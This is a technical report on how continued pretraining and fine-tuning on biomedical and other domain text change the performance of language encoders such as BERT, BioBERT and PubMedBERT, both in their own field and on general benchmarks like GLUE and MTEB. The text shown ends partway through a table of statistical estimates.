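# Domain specialisation and general performance in fine-tuned language encoders

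## What is a language encoder, and what does fine-tuning on a narrow corpus change?

A language encoder is a neural network that turns text into vectors, lists of numbers that other programs can compare and sort. Semantic search, document classification and duplicate detection use encoders. Developers usually train an encoder on a large, varied body of text, then train it further on text from the field where it will be used, such as medical papers or contracts. BioBERT, a biomedical version of Google's encoder BERT, is an early and widely used example. Specialisation often raises scores in the chosen field and lowers them on general benchmarks. The size of the drop depends heavily on the kind of further training and on how performance is measured.

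### From text to vectors

Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *BERT*, described the encoder that much of the later work builds on. BERT splits a text into tokens from a vocabulary of 30,000 words and word fragments. A common word is one token, while a rarer one such as "flightless" becomes "flight" plus "less". It puts a special classification token in front of every text. Each token starts as a learned vector. The network then adds a vector for the token's position and another for the sentence it belongs to, since BERT can take two sentences at once.

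These vectors then pass through a stack of layers, 12 in the smaller version of BERT and 24 in the larger. Each layer applies self-attention, which mixes some information from all the other tokens, both left and right, into each token's vector. The word "cold" therefore ends up with different vectors in a weather report and a doctor's note. The smaller BERT has 110 million adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights, and outputs a vector of 768 numbers for each token.

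Most applications need a single vector for the whole text, usually called an embedding. Baidya (2026), in *Choosing a Text Embedding Model*, lists the usual ways to get one: average all the token vectors, take the vector of the classification token, or (less often) take the maximum in each position. Two embeddings $u$ and $v$ can then be compared by cosine similarity,

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|},$$

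which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The length of the vectors drops out.

### Masked-word training

BERT learns its weights mainly from a fill-in-the-blank exercise that needs no human labels. The training program picks 15% of the tokens in a text at random. In Devlin and colleagues' example, "my dog is hairy", it picks "hairy". It replaces the word with a mask symbol 80% of the time, replaces it with a random word ("my dog is apple") 10% of the time, and leaves it unchanged 10% of the time. The network then predicts the original word from the final vector at that position by assigning a probability to every token in the vocabulary. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to "hairy", which is about 0.7 for a probability of one half and 2.3 for one tenth. The program adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce the loss. It includes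 random and unchanged words because the mask symbol never appears in ordinary use, so training only on masks would create a mismatch between training and use.

BERT trained this way for about 40 passes over 3.3 billion words of books and English Wikipedia. It also trained on predicting whether one sentence followed another in the source text. Neither task requires the cosine between two embeddings to track how close the texts are in meaning. Devlin and colleagues note that the classification token's vector is not a meaningful summary of a sentence before fine-tuning.

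### Three kinds of further training

"Fine-tuning on a domain corpus" can refer to any of three procedures, and papers do not always make clear which one they mean.

**Continued pretraining** extends the same masked-word training to text from one field. It needs a lot of raw text but no labels, and it can change all the encoder's weights. Gururangan, Marasović and colleagues (2020), in *Don't Stop Pretraining*, did this with RoBERTa, a successor to BERT with the same architecture and a much larger training corpus. They trained the biomedical version on 2.68 million full papers, about 7.55 billion tokens, in a single pass of 12,500 steps. Its masked-word loss on unseen biomedical papers fell from 1.32 to 0.99. They also tried a variant that needs far less compute, making 100 passes over only the task's own unlabelled text.

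**Supervised fine-tuning** needs labelled examples of one task, anywhere from a few hundred to several hundred thousand. The developer puts a small output layer, the head, on top of the encoder and trains both together. For BERT with three possible labels the head adds only 3 × 768 = 2,304 weights to the existing 110 million, but the standard recipe updates all of them. (Training the head alone while the encoder stays frozen is a separate technique, linear probing.)

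Fine-tuning can update every weight in an encoder but change some layers very little. In *What Happens To BERT Embeddings During Fine-tuning?*, Merchant, Rahimtoroghi and colleagues (2020) compared BERT's internal vectors before and after supervised fine-tuning and found that most of the change was in the top layers. On a general inference task, accuracy held up well even when they froze the lower layers and fine-tuned only the top few. Vectors also changed more for sentences like the training data than for ordinary Wikipedia sentences. The pattern varies with the task, since fine-tuning on dependency parsing, a grammatical analysis task, changed layers further down the network.

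**Contrastive fine-tuning** works on the embeddings themselves. Its raw material is pairs of texts that belong together, for instance a question and the passage that answers it. Gao, Yao and Chen (2021), in *SimCSE*, use the following loss for pair $i$ in a batch of $N$ pairs:

$$\ell_i = -\log \frac{e^{\mathrm{sim}(h_i,\,h_i^+)/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{\mathrm{sim}(h_i,\,h_j^+)/\tau}}$$

Here $h_i$ is the embedding of a text, $h_i^+$ is the embedding of its partner, and $\mathrm{sim}$ is cosine similarity. The temperature $\tau$ sets how sharply the loss responds to differences in similarity. The loss is small when a text is closer to its own partner than to the partners of the other texts in the batch. Training therefore updates all the encoder's weights to bring matching texts closer together and move non-matching texts further apart.

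The pairs can be made without human annotators. In the unsupervised version of SimCSE, Gao and colleagues feed the same sentence through the encoder twice. Dropout, which randomly switches off some units during training, makes the two vectors slightly different, so they can serve as a pair. The supervised version uses 314,000 human-written pairs in which one sentence logically follows from the other, and adds a contradicting sentence to each as an especially hard non-match.

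### Inference and similarity

Natural language inference (NLI) is one of two tasks often used to test what an encoder has kept after fine-tuning. The model must decide whether one sentence, the premise, entails a second, contradicts it, or does neither (the "neutral" label). *GLUE* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2018) gives a general example. The premise "I have never seen a hummingbird not flying" is neutral towards "I have never seen a hummingbird", because the speaker may have seen one in flight. Swapping the two sentences changes the label to entailment.

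Clinical sentence pairs require medical knowledge. In *Lessons from Natural Language Inference in the Clinical Domain*, Romanov and Shivade (2018) built the MedNLI dataset from hospital notes, with four clinicians writing the second sentences. For example, the premise "She was not able to speak, but appeared to comprehend well" entails "Patient had aphasia". The inference is simple for someone who knows what aphasia is. MedNLI has 14,049 pairs, which is small compared with the general NLI datasets, because annotators need medical training and access to patient records is restricted.

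In semantic textual similarity (STS), a model predicts a number for how similar two sentences are in meaning, instead of a label. On a general-domain scale with a maximum of 5, the invented captions "A man is playing a guitar" and "Someone plays the guitar" would score near the top, and either one paired with a sentence about rainfall would score near the bottom. The biomedical counterpart is BIOSSES, a set of 100 sentence pairs that five experts rated from 0 to 4. *Neural sentence embedding models for semantic similarity estimation in the biomedical domain* gives an example pair that scores 4, in which one sentence reports that up-regulation of the molecule miR-146a "was also detected in cervical cancer tissues" and the other states the same finding in different words. According to *An extensive benchmark study on biomedical text generation and mining with ChatGPT*, a score of 2 means that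 two sentences are not equivalent but share some details.

STS results are usually Spearman correlations multiplied by 100. The correlation compares the encoder's ranking of the pairs with the human raters' ranking, so the absolute cosines do not matter. BIOSSES has only 100 pairs, so its results are rather noisy.

### GLUE and MTEB

GLUE is a collection of nine English tasks that Wang and colleagues assembled from existing datasets. Four of them matter most for specialised encoders. The last column gives the test scores that Devlin and colleagues report for the smaller BERT.

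| Task | Question | Training examples | Measure | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | Entailment, contradiction or neutral? | 393,000 | Accuracy | 84.6 / 83.4 |
| RTE | Entailment or not? | 2,500 | Accuracy | 66.4 |
| STS-B | How similar are two sentences? | 5,700 | Correlation | 85.8 |
| CoLA | Is the sentence grammatical? | 8,500 | Matthews correlation | 52.1 |

Matthews correlation runs from −1 to 1 (here multiplied by 100), and uninformed guessing scores 0. The other five tasks cover film-review sentiment, paraphrases, duplicate questions, whether a sentence answers a question, and what a pronoun refers to. GLUE's overall score is the unweighted average of its task scores, so RTE, with 2,500 training examples, counts as much as MNLI, with 393,000.

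*MTEB* (Muennighoff, Tazi and colleagues, 2022) introduced a benchmark for embeddings that originally had 58 datasets in eight task types: classification, clustering, retrieval, reranking, pair classification, semantic textual similarity (STS), summary scoring and matching translations. Each task type has its own main measure. STS uses the Spearman correlation of cosine similarities, and retrieval uses nDCG@10, which gives higher scores when relevant documents appear near the top of the first ten results. The headline score is the average over all datasets. On the English part, plain BERT with averaged token vectors scored 38.33, and BERT after supervised SimCSE training scored 48.72. The gap was much wider on STS alone, where they scored 54.36 and 79.12.

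*MMTEB* (Enevoldsen, Chung and colleagues, 2025) has since expanded MTEB to more than 500 tasks in over 250 languages. Its revised English version has 41 tasks and leaves out datasets that developers often train on, such as the search collection MS MARCO. Scores from the old and new versions are not interchangeable. As of mid-2026, Baidya still calls MTEB the de facto reference leaderboard for embedding models.

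### In-domain and out-of-distribution text

Gururangan and colleagues use "domain" to mean a distribution over language that characterises a topic or genre. Text is in-domain when it comes from the same kind of source as the fine-tuning data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) otherwise. The boundary is blurry. Gururangan and colleagues found that product reviews and news share 40% of their 10,000 most frequent words. GLUE includes a mild OOD test. The table gives two MNLI accuracies, one for text from the same sources as the training data and one for text from other sources, and BERT scores 1.2 points lower on the second.

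General prose is out-of-distribution (OOD) relative to the biomedical papers used in the second round of training, even though the encoder was trained on general prose in the first round. A drop in performance on general prose is therefore a loss of ability the encoder had before fine-tuning, unlike poor performance on a kind of text it was never trained on.

### Retrained and direct evaluation

There are two common ways to look for such a loss. In a **retrained evaluation**, the tester fine-tunes the specialised encoder again on a general task such as MNLI, then scores the result. GLUE results for encoders like BERT usually come from this method. In a **direct evaluation**, the tester scores the specialised encoder on general text without further training. MTEB is direct except for its classification tasks, where it trains a logistic regression classifier on the frozen embeddings. Romanov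 and Shivade drew a similar distinction for models moving from general to clinical text. They called it direct transfer when they tested a general model on clinical pairs without training it on any, and sequential transfer when they trained it on clinical pairs first.

Even without domain specialisation, an encoder's score can depend heavily on whether its raw embeddings are compared directly or it is first trained on the task. *Sentence-BERT* (Reimers and Gurevych, 2019) tested plain BERT on STS-B, a sentence-similarity benchmark, by comparing averaged token vectors with cosine similarity. The correlation was 46.35, below the 58.02 of GloVe, an older method that gives each word the same vector in every context. Using the classification token's vector instead gave 16.50. After training on the 5,749 STS-B training pairs, the same network reached 84.67, still using cosine similarity. Most of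 the information needed for the task could be reached from the original weights, but the raw embeddings did not present it in a form that cosine similarity could use.

A small example shows how this can hide or expose damage. Suppose embeddings have just two numbers. Pair A is (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1), with a cosine of 0.98. Pair B is (1, 0.3) and (0.2, 0.3), with a cosine of 0.77. Now suppose specialised training multiplies the second number by ten, perhaps because it is useful in the new field. Pair A's cosine drops to 0 and pair B's rises to 0.97, which reverses their ranking. A newly trained linear head can divide its second weight by ten and give the same answers as before. No information has been lost, but a direct test of cosine similarity would still show severe damage. Retraining the whole encoder can hide even more damage, because it can also move the encoder's own weights back and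 adds thousands of new general examples.

Real models can also become worse at predicting words in other fields, yet perform almost as well as the original after retraining on tasks from those fields. Gururangan and colleagues measured specialised versions of RoBERTa on text from other fields and retrained some of them on tasks from those fields. The biomedical version's masked-word loss on Amazon reviews was 2.59, against 2.10 for the original. After retraining to judge whether reviews are helpful, both models scored 65.1. After retraining on film-review sentiment, the biomedical version scored 94.1, against 95.0 for the original. The computer-science version had a larger gap in loss on news, at 1.92 against 1.08. These losses use natural logarithms, so the typical probability on the correct word fell from about 34% to 15%. After retraining on 115,000 labelled news articles, the computer-science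 version sorted them by topic almost as well as the original, scoring 93.5 against 93.9.

Retraining did not restore performance on every task. On a test of whether news articles are politically one-sided, with only 515 labelled training examples, the computer-science version scored 76.4, against 86.6 for the original model. The ten-point gap is imprecise because the test set has only 65 articles and scores vary considerably between runs. The two news tasks also differ in more than size. Still, the gap is what one would expect if retraining can repair the damage when labels are plentiful but not when they are scarce.

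The right protocol depends on how the encoder will be used. A developer who plans to train the encoder for another task needs the retrained score, which measures how good a starting point it is. If the encoder already runs in a search engine, the direct score shows how it will handle general text. Both scores need the original encoder, tested in the same way, as the baseline, because a poor direct score may predate specialisation. Plain BERT, for example, scores only 46.35 on STS-B when tested directly.

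## Why does training on a field's own text raise scores in that field?

To predict a hidden word in a biomedical paper, an encoder has to learn how such papers use words, and much of what it learns also helps with labelled tasks in the field. The text has to be relevant, since extra training on unrelated text usually lowers scores. A vocabulary built for the field also helps, but the measured benefit is small.

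### BioBERT's recipe and gains

In *BioBERT*, Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2019) continued the smaller BERT's original training, this time on biomedical text. Version 1.0 trained for 200,000 steps on 4.5 billion words of abstracts from PubMed, an index of biomedical papers, and for 270,000 steps on 13.5 billion words of full articles from the archive PubMed Central. Version 1.1 used only the abstracts but trained for a million steps, which took nearly 23 days on eight graphics processors.

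Lee and colleagues kept BERT's vocabulary, partly so they could reuse BERT's weights. "Immunoglobulin" therefore enters the network in seven pieces (I-mm-uno-g-lo-bul-in). They expected the network to learn what such sequences mean through further training.

They then fine-tuned BERT and BioBERT on labelled data for three kinds of task. In named entity recognition, the model marks every mention of entities such as diseases or genes. In relation extraction, it predicts whether a sentence states a link between two entities. In question answering, it extracts the answer from a passage. The first two tasks are scored by F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the model's answers that are right) and recall (the share of the right answers it finds). Question answering is scored by mean reciprocal rank, which gives full credit when the right answer is first on the model's list, half credit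 when it is second, and so on.

| Task | Dataset | BERT | BioBERT v1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entities: diseases | NCBI Disease | 85.6 | 89.7 |
| Entities: diseases | BC5CDR | 82.4 | 87.2 |
| Entities: chemicals | BC4CHEMD | 90.0 | 92.4 |
| Entities: species | LINNAEUS | 87.6 | 88.2 |
| Relations: protein–chemical | ChemProt | 73.7 | 76.5 |
| Relations: gene–disease | GAD | 79.3 | 79.8 |
| Relations: gene–disease | EU-ADR | 84.6 | 79.7 |
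| Questions | BioASQ 4b | 33.8 | 34.7 |
| Questions | BioASQ 5b | 44.3 | 51.6 |
| Questions | BioASQ 6b | 40.9 | 48.4 |

BioBERT v1.1 beat BERT on all nine named-entity recognition datasets, by 2.7 points on average, and on all three question-answering datasets. Its results on relation extraction were mixed. It scored five points below BERT on EU-ADR, but that gap is probably mostly noise, because the dataset has only 355 relations and the other versions of BioBERT all scored within two points of BERT.

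The abstract of the BioBERT paper reports gains over the best earlier systems of 0.62 points in entity recognition, 2.80 in relation extraction and 12.24 in question answering. These figures don't isolate the effect of biomedical training, because the earlier systems were not plain BERT. In question answering, BERT had already beaten them by 7.0 points, so biomedical training accounts for about 5.2 of the 12.24. In entity recognition, BERT scored 2.01 points below them, so biomedical training added about 2.6 points, more than the reported 0.62.

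### Relevant text or just more training?

BioBERT was trained for more steps than BERT and on more relevant text, so the extra steps alone might explain the gains. Gururangan and colleagues ran tests that also control for this. For eight tasks in four fields, they compared the original RoBERTa with a version trained further on text from the task's own field and another trained further on text from an unrelated field. The unrelated text was product reviews for the biomedical tasks, news for the computer-science tasks, computer-science papers for the news tasks, and biomedical papers for the review tasks.

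| Field | Task | RoBERTa | Own field | Unrelated field |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biomedicine | Chemical–protein relations | 81.9 | 84.2 | 79.4 |
| Biomedicine | Role of each sentence in a trial abstract | 87.2 | 87.6 | 86.9 |
| Computer science | Purpose of a citation | 63.0 | 75.4 | 66.4 |
| Computer science | Relations between concepts | 77.3 | 80.8 | 79.2 |
| News | One-sided or not | 86.6 | 88.2 | 76.4 |
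| News | Topic | 93.9 | 93.9 | 93.5 |
| Reviews | Helpful or not | 65.1 | 66.5 | 65.1 |
| Reviews | Film-review sentiment | 95.0 | 95.4 | 94.1 |

Training on the task's own field raised seven of the eight scores and left the eighth unchanged. The average gain was about 8 points in computer science, 1.4 in biomedicine, and less than 1 in news and reviews, whose vocabulary is closer to RoBERTa's original training text. The computer-science average depends heavily on the citation task, which has only 139 test examples. Training on unrelated text lowered five scores. It raised both computer-science scores, but by much less than training on computer-science papers did, so extra training alone explains little of the benefit.

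Training on text from the same field can lower a score if the text comes from a different task. Gururangan and colleagues trained one encoder on the unlabelled trial abstracts and then fine-tuned it on the chemical–protein task. It scored 80.4, below the original RoBERTa's 81.9, while an encoder first trained on the chemical–protein task's own unlabelled text scored 82.6. A small corpus can also work as well as a large one if its text is similar to the task's. For the citation task, they took a sample of a million computer-science sentences and picked the 500 nearest to each sentence in the task. Training on those gave a score of 75.5, compared with 75.4 from training on the full 48 gigabytes of papers.

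Gonzalez-Gutierrez and Quattoni (2025), in *Domain Pre-training Impact on Representations*, tested whether a simple measure of similarity predicts which text will help. They used seven corpora, ranging from 56,000 words of short questions to 100 million words of online comments, and trained BERT-style encoders on each, both from scratch and starting from BERT. They then froze the encoders and trained simple classifiers on the embeddings for nine tasks, with 100 to 1,000 labelled examples, so retraining could not repair the encoder itself. One of their similarity measures is the share of the task's word sequences that also occur in the training corpus:

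$$\text{coverage} = \frac{|N_t \cap N_c|}{|N_t|}$$

Here $N_t$ is the set of distinct words and short word sequences in the task's text, and $N_c$ is the same for the corpus. If 600 of a task's 1,000 distinct sequences occur in the corpus, coverage is 0.6. Across the nine tasks, coverage had a rank correlation of 0.74 with the change in classifier performance after continued pretraining. A second measure that also accounts for frequency had a correlation of 0.57. Continued pretraining helped most when the corpus matched the task, and a poor match sometimes left the embeddings worse than BERT's.

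Encoders trained from scratch on a matching corpus mostly performed about as well as BERT, which was trained on 3.3 billion words. The exception was the encoder trained on the 56,000-word corpus, which was too small. These results suggest that a relevant corpus can be much smaller and still give similar results. However, each matching corpus was the unlabelled training text of the dataset under test, and a developer who collects papers from a whole field will rarely get a match that close.

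### Word senses, word combinations and style

In everyday English a promoter organises concerts or boxing matches, while in genetics it is a stretch of DNA where the cell starts reading a gene. BERT's vocabulary includes "promoter" as a single token, so if BERT handles the genetic sense badly, the cause is probably too few examples in its training text rather than the tokeniser. Biomedical pretraining provides more examples. To fill the gap in a sentence like "the mutation lies in the ___ region of the gene", the network has to connect "promoter" with genes and mutations, and the same connection helps later when it has to mark gene names or link a gene to a disease.

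Lee and colleagues give some sample predictions that fit this account. In a sentence that begins "Like the DMA, but unlike all other mammalian class II A genes", BioBERT marked DMA as a gene and BERT did not. When asked which bacterium causes the skin infection erythrasma, BERT gave only the genus, "Corynebacterium", while BioBERT gave the full species name, "Corynebacterium minutissimum". A few samples cannot show how much of the overall gain comes from such cases.

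The style of the training text also affects scores, even when the subject stays roughly the same. Hospital notes and research papers mention many of the same diseases and drugs, but notes are informal and full of abbreviations. ClinicalBERT is a version of BioBERT with further training on hospital notes from the MIMIC-III database. In *Domain-Specific Language Model Pretraining for Biomedical Natural Language Processing*, Gu, Tinn and colleagues (2021) tested it on BLURB, their benchmark of 13 datasets drawn from biomedical papers. It scored 77.3, against 80.3 for BioBERT and 76.1 for BERT, so the training on notes had removed roughly 70% of BioBERT's advantage over BERT.

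To protect privacy, the MIMIC notes have placeholders in place of patients' names and other identifying details, so an encoder that trains on them sees few realistic names in context. Sounack, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *BioClinical ModernBERT*, suggest that this is why ClinicalBERT scored only 74.2 at finding names and dates in nursing notes. Their own encoder, which also trained on notes with realistic made-up names, scored 82.7. The explanation sounds plausible, but their other results do not support it well. BioBERT had never seen the placeholders and scored 74.3, while Clinical-Longformer, another encoder with further training on MIMIC-III notes, scored 82.3.

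### What a domain vocabulary changes

A tokeniser's vocabulary depends on the text used to build it. Byte-pair encoding, a common method, starts with single characters and repeatedly adds the most frequent combination of two existing entries until the vocabulary is full. BERT uses a close variant. Most drug and enzyme names appear too rarely in Wikipedia and books to be among BERT's 30,000 entries. Gu and colleagues instead built a vocabulary from PubMed abstracts and used it for a new encoder, PubMedBERT.

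| Term | BERT's pieces | PubMedBERT's pieces |
|---|---|---|
| naloxone (drug) | na-lo-xon-e | naloxone |
| chloramphenicol (drug) | ch-lor-amp-hen-ico-l | chloramphenicol |
| acetyltransferase (enzyme) | ace-ty-lt-ran-sf-eras-e | acetyltransferase |
| nephroblastoma (kidney cancer) | ne-ph-ro-bla-sto-ma | nephr-oblastoma |

With BERT's vocabulary, the network has to use some of its capacity to reassemble "naloxone" from four fragments unrelated to medicine. Keeping words whole also shortens the input. Texts in a drug-interaction dataset average 106 tokens with BERT's vocabulary and 76 with PubMedBERT's. This can reduce how much of a long text is cut off, because both encoders accept at most 512 tokens. In BLURB's version of BioASQ, a set of yes/no questions with reference passages, the average input is 702 tokens with BERT's vocabulary and 541 with PubMedBERT's. An input of average length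 would lose 27% of its tokens with BERT's vocabulary and 5% with PubMedBERT's.

The vocabulary's effect on scores is less clear. In Gu and colleagues' main comparison, the model with a PubMed vocabulary scored 81.16 on BLURB and the model with BERT's vocabulary scored 79.96. BLURB averages scores within each of six task types and then averages the six results, which gives small question-answering datasets a lot of weight. One of these, BioASQ, has 140 test questions and accounts for about 0.93 points of the 1.2-point difference. The model with BERT's vocabulary also continued training from BERT's weights, while the other started from scratch, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of vocabulary.

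Another two encoders were both trained on general text and then on PubMed, but one used a biomedical vocabulary and the other, BioBERT, used a general one. The encoder with the biomedical vocabulary scored slightly lower overall, 80.03 against 80.34. It did better on ten of the eleven datasets outside question answering, usually by about a point or less, but scored more than five points lower on each of the two question-answering datasets. A biomedical vocabulary seems likely to help modestly with entities and relations, but the question-answering results are too erratic to support much of a conclusion.

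The pieces into which a tokeniser splits words also do not need to be meaningful. Medical terms combine Greek and Latin parts, so "nephroblastoma" should split into nephr-o-blastoma. In *Biomedical Language Models are Robust to Sub-optimal Tokenization*, Jiménez Gutiérrez, Sun and Su (2023) scored tokenisers on how well their splits match human ones. BERT's scored 16.2 out of 100, PubMedBERT's 19.2, and a tokeniser they designed for the purpose 48.5. They then pretrained two encoders on the same biomedical text, one with their tokeniser and one with PubMedBERT's. The two recognised entities almost equally well, and which one was slightly ahead varied by dataset. The network can evidently learn a term from odd fragments if the term appears often enough. Both vocabularies were biomedical, though, so the experiment does not show that a general vocabulary would have done as well.

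### From a general encoder or from scratch?

The vocabulary question is part of a wider dispute about whether general pretraining helps a biomedical encoder. Gu and colleagues argued that transfer from general text helps when text in the target field is scarce. Biomedicine has more than 30 million abstracts in PubMed, so a biomedical encoder can learn the language from those alone. They also argued that further training may never fully undo a poor starting point. They therefore trained PubMedBERT from random weights on 14 million abstracts, about 3.2 billion words.

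PubMedBERT scored 81.16 on BLURB, ahead of BioBERT (80.34), SciBERT (78.86) and BERT (76.11). Like PubMedBERT, SciBERT was trained from scratch, but on a mixture of biomedical and computer-science papers. RoBERTa scored only 76.46 despite having by far the largest training corpus. PubMedBERT beat BioBERT on 11 of the 13 datasets, while BioBERT did better on NCBI Disease and on PubMedQA, a set of research questions. BioBERT scored 4.2 points higher than BERT, and PubMedBERT 5.1 points higher, so most of the improvement came from biomedical text and did not require training from scratch.

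Part of PubMedBERT's lead over BioBERT may come from a different change, whole-word masking. If training hides only the piece "xon" in na-lo-xon-e, the network can predict it from the other pieces without using the rest of the sentence. Whole-word masking hides all four pieces at once. PubMedBERT scored 79.62 without whole-word masking, which was lower than BioBERT's score.

The best evidence for starting from scratch comes from comparing two encoders with the same vocabulary and total compute. The one that split its training between general text and PubMed scored 80.03, and the one trained only on PubMed scored 81.16. A third encoder, trained only on PubMed for half as long, scored 80.23. General pretraining gave no visible advantage here, though BioASQ again accounts for about 0.7 of the 1.1-point gap between the first two.

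Unstable fine-tuning caused part of BioBERT's disadvantage. In *Fine-Tuning Large Neural Language Models for Biomedical Natural Language Processing*, Tinn, Cheng and colleagues (2021) compared larger versions of BioBERT and PubMedBERT on small datasets. With ordinary fine-tuning, BioBERT scored 84.9 on sentence similarity and PubMedBERT scored 91.1. When they reset the top layer to random values before fine-tuning, the scores rose to 91.5 and 92.7. On question answering, a wide gap remained whichever method they used, with best scores of 67.0 for BioBERT and 80.4 for PubMedBERT.

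Some recent developers include both general and specialised text in a single training plan. For example, *Where Does the Signal Live?*, a 2026 paper on French medical encoders, describes an encoder that trains on 500 billion tokens from a broad mix and then on 200 billion from the mix's biomedical and clinical part.

### Biomedical encoders since 2025

The main English biomedical encoders of 2025 returned to BioBERT's approach but started from a stronger model. ModernBERT is a general encoder trained on two trillion tokens, with a vocabulary of about 50,000 and an input limit of 8,192 tokens. In *Clinical ModernBERT*, Lee, Wu and Chiang (2025) continued its training on 13 billion tokens of PubMed abstracts, hospital notes and medical codes with their descriptions. They masked medical terms more often than other words to focus more of the training on specialist language.

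In the Clinical ModernBERT paper's own tests, BioBERT had a higher F1 than Clinical ModernBERT on two tasks with short texts. It scored 91.9 against 86.5 at labelling sentences from PubMed abstracts and 79.4 against 76.6 at recognising medical entities. Clinical ModernBERT did better at classifying patient records and at retrieving relevant texts for patient descriptions, where its nDCG@10 was 0.217 against BioBERT's 0.196.

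BioClinical ModernBERT, from Sounack and colleagues, used a larger corpus: 50.7 billion tokens of papers and 2.8 billion of clinical text. They trained on both together first and then on the clinical text alone. Their results for the smaller models were:

| Encoder | Chemical–protein relations | Conditions in patient notes | X-ray findings | Social history | Names and dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
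| BioBERT | 89.5 | 26.6 | 94.9 | 55.8 | 74.3 |
| ModernBERT (general) | 89.5 | 48.4 | 94.0 | 53.1 | 78.3 |
| Clinical ModernBERT | 86.9 | 54.9 | 93.7 | 53.8 | 44.4 |
| BioClinical ModernBERT | 89.9 | 58.1 | 95.1 | 58.5 | 82.7 |

Specialised training does not guarantee improvement. Clinical ModernBERT scored 34 points below ModernBERT, the general encoder it started from, at finding names and dates. Sounack and colleagues suspect that training on short sequences of 128 tokens hurt its scores. BioBERT, which is six years older, beat Clinical ModernBERT on four of the five tasks. On chemical–protein relations, BioBERT tied with ModernBERT and scored only 0.4 points below BioClinical ModernBERT.

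BioBERT's 512-token limit may contribute to its very low score on patient notes, which are long, but cannot fully explain it. *A Causal Language Modeling Detour Improves Encoder Continued Pretraining* (Touchent and de la Clergerie, 2026) reports 52.0 on the same dataset for PubMedBERT, which has the same limit, and 48.4 for the general ModernBERT.

Touchent and de la Clergerie also recently compared encoders on 11 English biomedical tasks. PubMedBERT and BioClinical ModernBERT both averaged 77.0, and the general ModernBERT averaged 74.9. Their own encoder, ModernBERT-bio, averaged 78.0 in the smaller version and 78.7 in the larger. ModernBERT-bio spends most of its specialised training predicting the next word, then returns to predicting masked words. The smaller version averaged 77.7 when trained on the same text by predicting masked words throughout, so most of its gain over ModernBERT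 came from the biomedical text. PubMedBERT still scored highest on three tasks: recognising anatomical terms, recognising diseases, and classifying abstracts by the features of cancer they discuss.

Whether a newer encoder outperforms an older one can also depend on what developers build on top of them. In *From Retrieval to Typed Decisions* (2026), the general ModernBERT was more accurate than PubMedBERT with one architecture (71.6 to 67.3), but the two scored about the same with another (66.5 and 66.9).

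## How much do BioBERT and similar models lose when retrained on general tasks?

After retraining, BioBERT scores about one or two points below BERT on large tests of general inference and less than a point below it on sentence similarity. Some of its larger losses on small tasks reflect differences of only a few answers. BioBERT does much worse at judging whether a sentence is grammatical, where it scores 20 points lower. Encoders for manufacturing and software engineering lose roughly three to five points on average across general benchmarks, though some of the comparisons behind those figures are uneven.

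### BioBERT on GLUE

In *An Empirical Investigation Towards Efficient Multi-Domain Language Model Pre-training*, Arumae, Sun and Bhatia (2020) fine-tuned BERT and BioBERT on each of the nine GLUE tasks.

| Task | What the model decides | BERT | BioBERT | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | Entailment, contradiction or neutral | 84.01 | 83.19 | −0.82 |
| RTE | Entailment or not | 64.98 | 60.29 | −4.69 |
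| STS-B | How similar two sentences are | 88.13 | 87.40 | −0.73 |
| CoLA | Whether a sentence is grammatical | 57.82 | 37.78 | −20.04 |
| SST-2 | Film-review sentiment | 92.09 | 89.68 | −2.41 |
| MRPC | Whether two sentences are paraphrases | 86.74 | 88.44 | +1.70 |
| QQP | Whether two questions are duplicates | 87.49 | 86.96 | −0.53 |
| QNLI | Whether a sentence answers a question | 90.79 | 89.79 | −1.00 |
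| WNLI | What a pronoun refers to | 53.52 | 28.17 | −25.35 |

BERT averages 78.4 across the nine GLUE tasks and BioBERT averages 72.4. Arumae and colleagues report this six-point gap as a 7.64% deterioration relative to BERT's average. CoLA and WNLI account for 84% of the gap. On the other seven tasks, BioBERT loses an average of 1.2 points.

BioBERT's 20-point loss on CoLA is unlikely to be noise. The development set has about 1,000 sentences, so the difference between two Matthews correlations has a standard error of very roughly 3 points.

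It is less clear why grammar should suffer most. In CoLA, a model must accept sentences like "The boy seems to be asleep" and reject ones like "The boy seems sleeping" (an invented pair). One possible reason is that BERT's original training text included books, which contain dialogue, questions and commands that are rare in research papers. CoLA also has far fewer training examples than MNLI, so retraining has less chance to repair any damage. But a shortage of labels can't be the whole explanation, because STS-B has even fewer examples than CoLA and BioBERT lost only 0.73 points there.

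### Which of these losses are larger than chance?

The largest drop in the table, from 53.52 to 28.17 on WNLI, is probably the least informative. WNLI's development set has only 71 pairs, so the drop is from 38 right answers to 20. Always choosing the more common label would score about 56. When Wang and colleagues introduced GLUE, they warned that some WNLI development pairs reuse training sentences with the opposite label, so a model that memorises its training data does worse than chance. BioBERT's score looks more like memorisation than a loss of language ability, and many researchers leave WNLI out of their GLUE results.

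RTE's development set has 277 pairs, and BioBERT got 13 fewer right than BERT. Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020), in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, explain how to judge such a difference with McNemar's test, the standard test for two classifiers scored on the same examples. It ignores every example that both models get right or both get wrong. If only BERT is right on $b$ examples and only BioBERT is right on $c$, the test statistic is

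$$\chi^2 = \frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c}$$

and a value above 3.84 is significant at the usual 5% level.

Arumae and colleagues do not give $b$ and $c$, but it is possible to estimate them. Card and colleagues compared the GLUE predictions of ten strong models and fitted a formula for how often two models are right or wrong together:

$$\text{overlap} \approx 0.414 + 0.582\,a - 0.466\,d$$

Here $a$ is the accuracy of the weaker model and $d$ is the difference in accuracy. For RTE, $a$ is 0.603 and $d$ is 0.047, which gives an overlap of 0.743. The two models would then differ on about 71 of the 277 pairs, with BERT alone right on 42 and BioBERT alone right on 29. The statistic is 13²/71, or 2.4. Two equally good models would differ by at least this much about one time in eight.

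The same calculation for three other tasks gives the following estimates.

| Task | Development examples | Net answers lost | Loss in points | Estimated standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 9,815 | 81 | 0.8 | 0.33 |
| QNLI | 5,463 | 55 | 1.0 | 0.35 |
| SST-2 | 872 | 21 | 2.4 | 0.9 |
| RTE | 277 | 13 | 4.7 | 3.0 |

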